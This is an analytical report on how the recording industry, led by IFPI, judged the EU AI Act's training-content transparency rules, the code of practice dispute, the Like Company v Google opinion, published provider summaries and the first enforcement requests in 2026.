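American and Chinese companies develop most of the largest models, so record labels care whether Article 53 covers copying done in those countries. The training-content summary does cover it, because the summary is a disclosure about a product on the EU market and applies wherever the provider is based.

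The copyright policy is more contentious. Under recital 106, a provider should comply "regardless of the jurisdiction in which the copyright-relevant acts" behind the training take place, so that no provider gains an advantage in Europe by applying lower standards elsewhere. This rule closely matches the July coalition's complaint about "AI laundering".

But copyright is territorial. EAPIL's *Which country's copyright law governs the training and development of generative AI* (2025) explains that the starting point in the EU and most other legal systems is to apply the law of the place where training happens. Quintais argues that the recital goes further than the article it is supposed to explain, which is a serious objection because a recital cannot create a duty by itself. "That's simply not how copyright law works", he said more bluntly in MLex's *If EU copyright and AI rules conflict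 over territoriality* (2025).

Communia also doubted that the EU could do this without an international agreement. Keller called the recital "a necessary intervention" because developers may train a model far from where people use it, though he was unsure it would be legally feasible.

A more modest reading avoids some of the difficulty by treating respect for European opt-outs as a condition the EU may set for selling a product in its market. A developer that ignored opt-outs when training a model in California would then risk a fine under the AI Act without infringing copyright in Germany. The label would gain leverage in licence talks but no claim for damages over the training copies.

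*Like Company v Google* is the first generative AI case before the Court of Justice of the European Union. A Hungarian news publisher alleges that Google used its articles to train Gemini and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. On 3 November 2026, Advocate General Szpunar proposed a solution for the judges to consider before they decide the case, but his opinion does not bind them (*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, 2026).

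Szpunar advised the Court not to answer the questions about training. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he gave two reasons: there was no evidence that Google had trained on the publisher's articles, and training is not an "online use" of a press publication, the only kind of use that the press publishers' right covers. A record company's right is not limited to online uses, so only the lack of evidence would be an obstacle for a label. IFPI and its allies wanted disclosure to provide that evidence.

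He nonetheless added, "for the sake of completeness", that the text and data mining exception generally permits developers to train on works and on other subject matter protected by related rights, which would include recordings. He rejected the argument that the "three-step test" requires a narrower reading. Under that test, an exception must be confined to special cases, not conflict with normal exploitation of a work, and not unreasonably harm the rightsholder.

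*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that developers may not take material from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites or circumvent technical protections, and that they must honour opt-outs. Szpunar accepted robots.txt as a valid way to opt out, and thought website terms might suffice if current crawlers can reliably interpret them. He said rightsholders could check compliance using the AI Act's training-content summary, but that summary may not show whether a developer copied any particular recording.

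Szpunar also considered whether EU law can protect rightsholders against training abroad, but in the part of the opinion that he called hypothetical. He warned that some of his views there were provisional and that he might refine them in later cases. The Court's press release includes no conclusion on training abroad. He did conclude that the press publishers' right could apply to chatbot answers without breaching the principle of territoriality. The opinion therefore supports the training exception much more strongly than it supports either side of the dispute over recital 106.

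The Court had not ruled by early December 2026, and Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs* listed the case as under deliberation. If the judges follow Szpunar, the judgment will leave the training questions unanswered. Quintais reports in *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2026) that Hungarian courts have referred two more cases on generative AI and copyright.

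## How IFPI judged the final text and its application

IFPI welcomed the AI Act several times during its passage, but said from the start that the law's value would depend on how the EU applied it. On 10 December 2023, the day after negotiators reached a deal, IFPI called it "constructive and encouraging". It noted that technical details were still open and said the final law and its "concrete application" had to preserve "meaningful transparency obligations".

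Parliament approved the text on 13 March 2024, and IFPI and seventeen other organisations responded the same day. In their *Joint statement from European creators and rightsholders* (2024), posted by the Society of Audiovisual Authors (SAA), they said the Act provided "first tools" for enforcing their rights. They said the template that the AI Office had yet to write had to make enforcement possible in practice, and that rightsholders had to be "formally and directly involved in its drafting".

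The signatories also slightly overstated what the law required. They said providers had to summarise "the works used for training", whereas the Act refers to "content". A provider can summarise content by naming datasets and websites, but a summary of works sounds more like a list of songs and books. The signatories' wording may have been loose drafting, but much of the later dispute was about this difference. In *EU AI Act "world-first" say music trade bodies* (2024), Complete Music Update (CMU) predicted a new round of lobbying over how the EU would implement the rules.

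### The dispute over the code of practice

That round concerned the template and the voluntary code of practice. In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen experts to draft the code, and about 1,000 participants could comment on it.

IFPI's coalition still supported the Act's aims that autumn. In IMPALA's *Joint letter of creators and rightholders organisations* (2024), dated 29 October, IFPI and 23 other bodies asked EU politicians for "meaningful implementation" and accused AI companies of taking content without permission "on an industrial scale". They did not say how detailed a summary should be. The coalition now included organisations for performers, featured artists and composers, which it had lacked in July 2023.

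By March 2025 the experts had produced a third draft of the code. IFPI and its allies said, "No code would be better than the fundamentally flawed third draft", as Meyer (2025) reported in *Publishers, journalists, and film producers attack 'fundamentally flawed' plan*. They complained that robots.txt was the only opt-out method the draft said developers must respect, and that the draft gave no guidance on how to comply with such methods. Developers would also no longer have to be open about how they handled opt-outs. The Commission replied that the code was a compromise and that it would look at the final draft before deciding whether to approve it.

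Record companies had a strong complaint about robots.txt, because they cannot edit that file on other companies' platforms. The claim that having no code would be better is less convincing. Without a code, providers would still have needed a copyright policy, but each would have decided for itself what to include.

### Who had access to the drafters

Rightsholders also believed that technology companies had more say over the code. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl investigated this using lobby papers and interviews with insiders. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* describes dedicated workshops where model developers met the chairs of the drafting groups. Fifteen US companies made up nearly half of the reported invitation list. About 350 other organisations took part in larger meetings, where they had to submit questions in advance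 and could not unmute themselves. Sources said they never received minutes of the developers' workshops.

The Commission denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants had used the same channels, according to Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. That is hard to reconcile with workshops open only to developers. There is a reasonable case for consulting the companies that must apply a code, and Google complained privately that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" developers. But rightsholders, whom the copyright chapter was supposed to help, had no equivalent meetings until late in the process, if at all. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were possible.

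The lobby papers are better evidence of influence than access alone, because they can be compared with the drafts. The early drafts asked developers to carry out copyright checks on datasets compiled by others. Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures would "reverse the burden of proof in relation to copyright law". In the third draft, developers only had to make "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information". This doesn't prove why the experts changed the text, but the companies got much of what they had asked for. Their objection echoed the argument of 2023, although the measures were much milder than the presumption of use that IFPI's coalition had wanted then, which would have reversed the burden of proof.

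The two groups also complained to the European Ombudsman about the consultancies that supported the drafting, as Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*. One consultancy, Wavestone, had recently won a Microsoft partner award. Sources said that the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised written comments, so they may have affected what the experts saw. But a public management professor told the investigators that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, and the findings do not connect the consultants to any particular change on copyright.

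In June 2025, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was again giving a few leading US companies privileged access as drafting came to an end.

### From campaign to rejection

On 20 May 2025 IFPI (2025) launched the #StayTrueToTheAct campaign. The campaign praised the Act but warned that the planned standard of implementation was low enough to "contravene EU law". That evening it held an event in Parliament, with speakers including Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA and the head of Universal Music France. According to IFPI's *Creators and industry leaders rally for faithful implementation of AI regulation* (2025), one of the two hosts was Brando Benifei, who had proposed the disclosure clause with Dragoş Tudorache in April 2023. The event clearly and publicly links IFPI to Benifei, but it took place two years after the proposal, so it doesn't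 show that IFPI had a hand in the original clause.

The campaigners wanted "transparency, consent, and remuneration" to be central to the Act's implementation. Article 53 covers only transparency, so the Commission could not have provided consent or remuneration by applying the Act faithfully.

The Commission published the code, the template and guidelines on the scope of the rules in July 2025. IFPI and 39 other organisations rejected all three on 30 July. IFPI's *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025) called the package "a missed opportunity" and said that the claim of "sufficient" transparency was "a betrayal of the EU AI Act's objectives". The signatories asked the Commission to revisit the package, and Parliament and the member states to challenge the process. The coalition had grown from twelve signatories in July 2023 to forty, and now included creators' own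 organisations, such as the International Federation of Musicians and several actors' and journalists' unions.

On the first of the two conditions of March 2024, officials consulted the signatories, who mentioned "extensive, highly detailed" engagement with the Commission, but did not give them the formal role in drafting that they wanted. Whether the condition about enforcement was met is a matter of judgment. The template does not identify individual recordings, so the coalition was right that the summary would be a weak tool.

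The signatories' accusation that the Commission had acted against the law's objectives was weaker. They quoted the aim of helping rightsholders "to exercise and enforce their rights", which comes from Recital 107. But that recital also protects trade secrets and does not call for technical detail. In the notice that accompanied the template, the Commission said it had weighed providers' need for confidentiality against the interests of rightsholders and others. The balance it struck is debatable, but the Act did call for it to weigh these interests.

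The final code was also stricter than the third draft, from March, on at least one point. The draft asked only for "reasonable efforts" to avoid crawling pirate sites, while signatories to the final code commit to exclude recognised persistent infringers. The final code has five copyright measures, according to Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025).

The Commission also faced pressure from the other side. According to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, the US government had sent it a letter objecting to the code, and technology businesses wanted it to delay enforcement of the Act, but it refused.

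### What providers have published

For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) looked for published summaries five months after the duty to publish them began. They used search engines and AI search tools, and checked model repositories, companies' legal pages and technical reports by hand. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found no summary from any of them. They then used an index of open-source models to find smaller developers.

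By mid-January 2026 the researchers had four documents labelled as summaries, plus an unlabelled one from Microsoft that resembled the template. They graded each against 242 questions, such as whether the provider had given its name and contact details. Each answer earned a full point, half a point or nothing, and more important questions carried more weight. "Transparency" covers clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, and "usefulness" covers how easily people can find and understand the information. One researcher scored the documents and another checked the scores.

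| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B Instruct | SpeakLeash | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

The good scores show that a small developer can complete the form, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a record company can use it. Bria reported training only on licensed data, for which the template requires little disclosure, but got an A for usefulness. The researchers graded how well providers had answered the Commission's questions, so a provider could do very well without identifying any works. They also assessed the documents rather than the training data behind them.

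Microsoft's document had missing sections and some strange answers. Microsoft answered the template's question about data sources by stating that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". Blankvoort and colleagues were unsure whether Microsoft meant the document as a summary under the Act.

They may have missed a summary, since the Act sets no single place to publish one. A missing summary was also not always a breach, because older models have until August 2027, but many major providers had released updated models since the template came out. Google and OpenAI had told Euractiv that they were still working to understand the requirements, and Mistral did not respond. The Commission couldn't yet fine anyone, which may explain the delay better than any difficulty in completing the six-page form.

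This supports rightsholders, though not quite on the point they argued. In July 2025 they complained that the template asked for too little. By January 2026 the largest developers had apparently not filled it in, which was a more basic problem.

### The first requests for information

The Commission's AI Office sent the first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after the Commission's enforcement powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, an article by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. The office also opened a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool. The whistleblower tool could matter to record companies, since an AI company's employee may know what a training set contains when nobody outside that company does.

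Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, confirmed in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, put the number of recipients at more than thirty. That figure covers all the subjects, so it is unclear how many companies had to answer questions about copyright.

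According to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a post on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, the copyright requests went especially to companies that had stayed out of voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published summaries. If so, the office was trying to close the gap that the researchers had found in January, and some providers still had not published a summary a year after the duty began. The blog is a weak source for this claim, however.

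Companies reply to the AI Office, not to rightsholders, and risk a fine if their answers are misleading. A record label would therefore benefit only indirectly, for instance if a request prompted a provider to publish its summary. It is not clear what the companies replied or whether any reply has led to a formal case.

### What IFPI wants in 2026

IFPI published its latest European policy programme, *Music in the EU* (2026), on 9 September 2026, about two weeks after the first requests. IFPI's tone had softened again. In its *EU Recorded Music Revenues Reach €6.0 Billion* (2026), its chief executive, Victoria Oakley, said "The framework is there" and that the priority was to make it work. *Music in the EU* includes the template and the code among the "tools" that the EU has given providers to help them meet their obligations, although IFPI had signed a statement rejecting both in July 2025.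 That statement was a compromise among forty organisations, and IFPI tends to be more diplomatic when it writes alone.

Its demands are not especially modest, though. IFPI wants developers to disclose the works they used one by one, or else to give a comprehensive list of their data sources. The Commission would add a mandatory second tier to the template:

1. The public summary would contain enough information for a rightsholder to make an initial judgment about whether and how a developer had used its material.
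2. A rightsholder seeking to license or enforce its rights could then request more detailed records of the training data in which it has a legitimate interest.

This would help a label whose music is on a large video platform. The public summary might name the platform, and the label could then ask about its own catalogue. The arrangement would also answer part of the trade-secret objection, because competitors would not see the detailed records. It essentially revives the July 2023 demand for records open to rightsholders.

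IFPI's claim that its proposals make use of existing tools is only partly convincing. Article 53 gives rightsholders no right to inspect records, and it does not bind deployers, although IFPI wants the two tiers to apply to them too. The Commission could ask for more detail in a revised template, but giving labels access to records or imposing duties on deployers would probably require new legislation.

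IFPI has revived the presumption of use in a weaker form. It asks the EU to consider encouraging member states to "ease the evidential burden" on rightsholders in court when a developer has not been transparent enough, as lawmakers have proposed in France. It also suggests new procedures for obtaining documents and liability for breaking the AI Act's rules. A court could ease the burden without presuming copying whenever records are missing, so developers would risk less than under the 2023 proposal. The evidential problem is real, as Szpunar's opinion in *Like Company v Google* showed two months later.

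IFPI argues that without effective transparency "there will be no effective licensing". Yet in the same programme it celebrates a growing licensing market, including deals that the AI music company KLAY signed with all three major record groups before it launched its service. These deals show that some developers will pay for licences without knowing whether a label could prove infringement, but not that others will. Small labels also have far less bargaining power than Universal, Sony or Warner.

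### New copyright rules, and IFPI's reservations

Politicians have meanwhile become more willing to reopen copyright law. On 10 March 2026, Parliament called for new rules to protect creative works from AI training (Euronews, *EU Parliament votes for 'permanent' fix for AI copyright*, 2026). The resolution does not bind the Commission. In November, Germany and ten other member states urged the Commission to propose legislation (Euronews, *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules*, 2026). Three days later, Hesse (2026) counted fifteen states in *KI und Urheberrecht*, including France, Poland and Spain, while Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) reported thirteen in December.

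France and Germany both resisted binding rules on foundation models in 2023, but Germany now leads the call for stronger copyright rules, with France's support.

This may not bring back the demands of 2023. Satellifacts says the governments aim to make AI companies pay creators. Payment goes further than disclosure but may not require a presumption of use. For example, if every developer had to pay into a common fund, a label would not need to prove that anyone had copied a particular track. It is less certain that Parliament or the governments would also change who has to prove copying in court.

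IFPI firmly opposes a payment scheme of that kind. It rejects statutory remuneration, compulsory licensing and mandatory collective management because they would take away a record company's power to refuse a licence or negotiate its own price. Performers may see it differently, since a statutory scheme can pay them directly instead of through their record contracts. IFPI also says that no assessment of EU copyright law can be credible until the EU has fully enforced its existing rules. The governments asked for a proposal as soon as possible.
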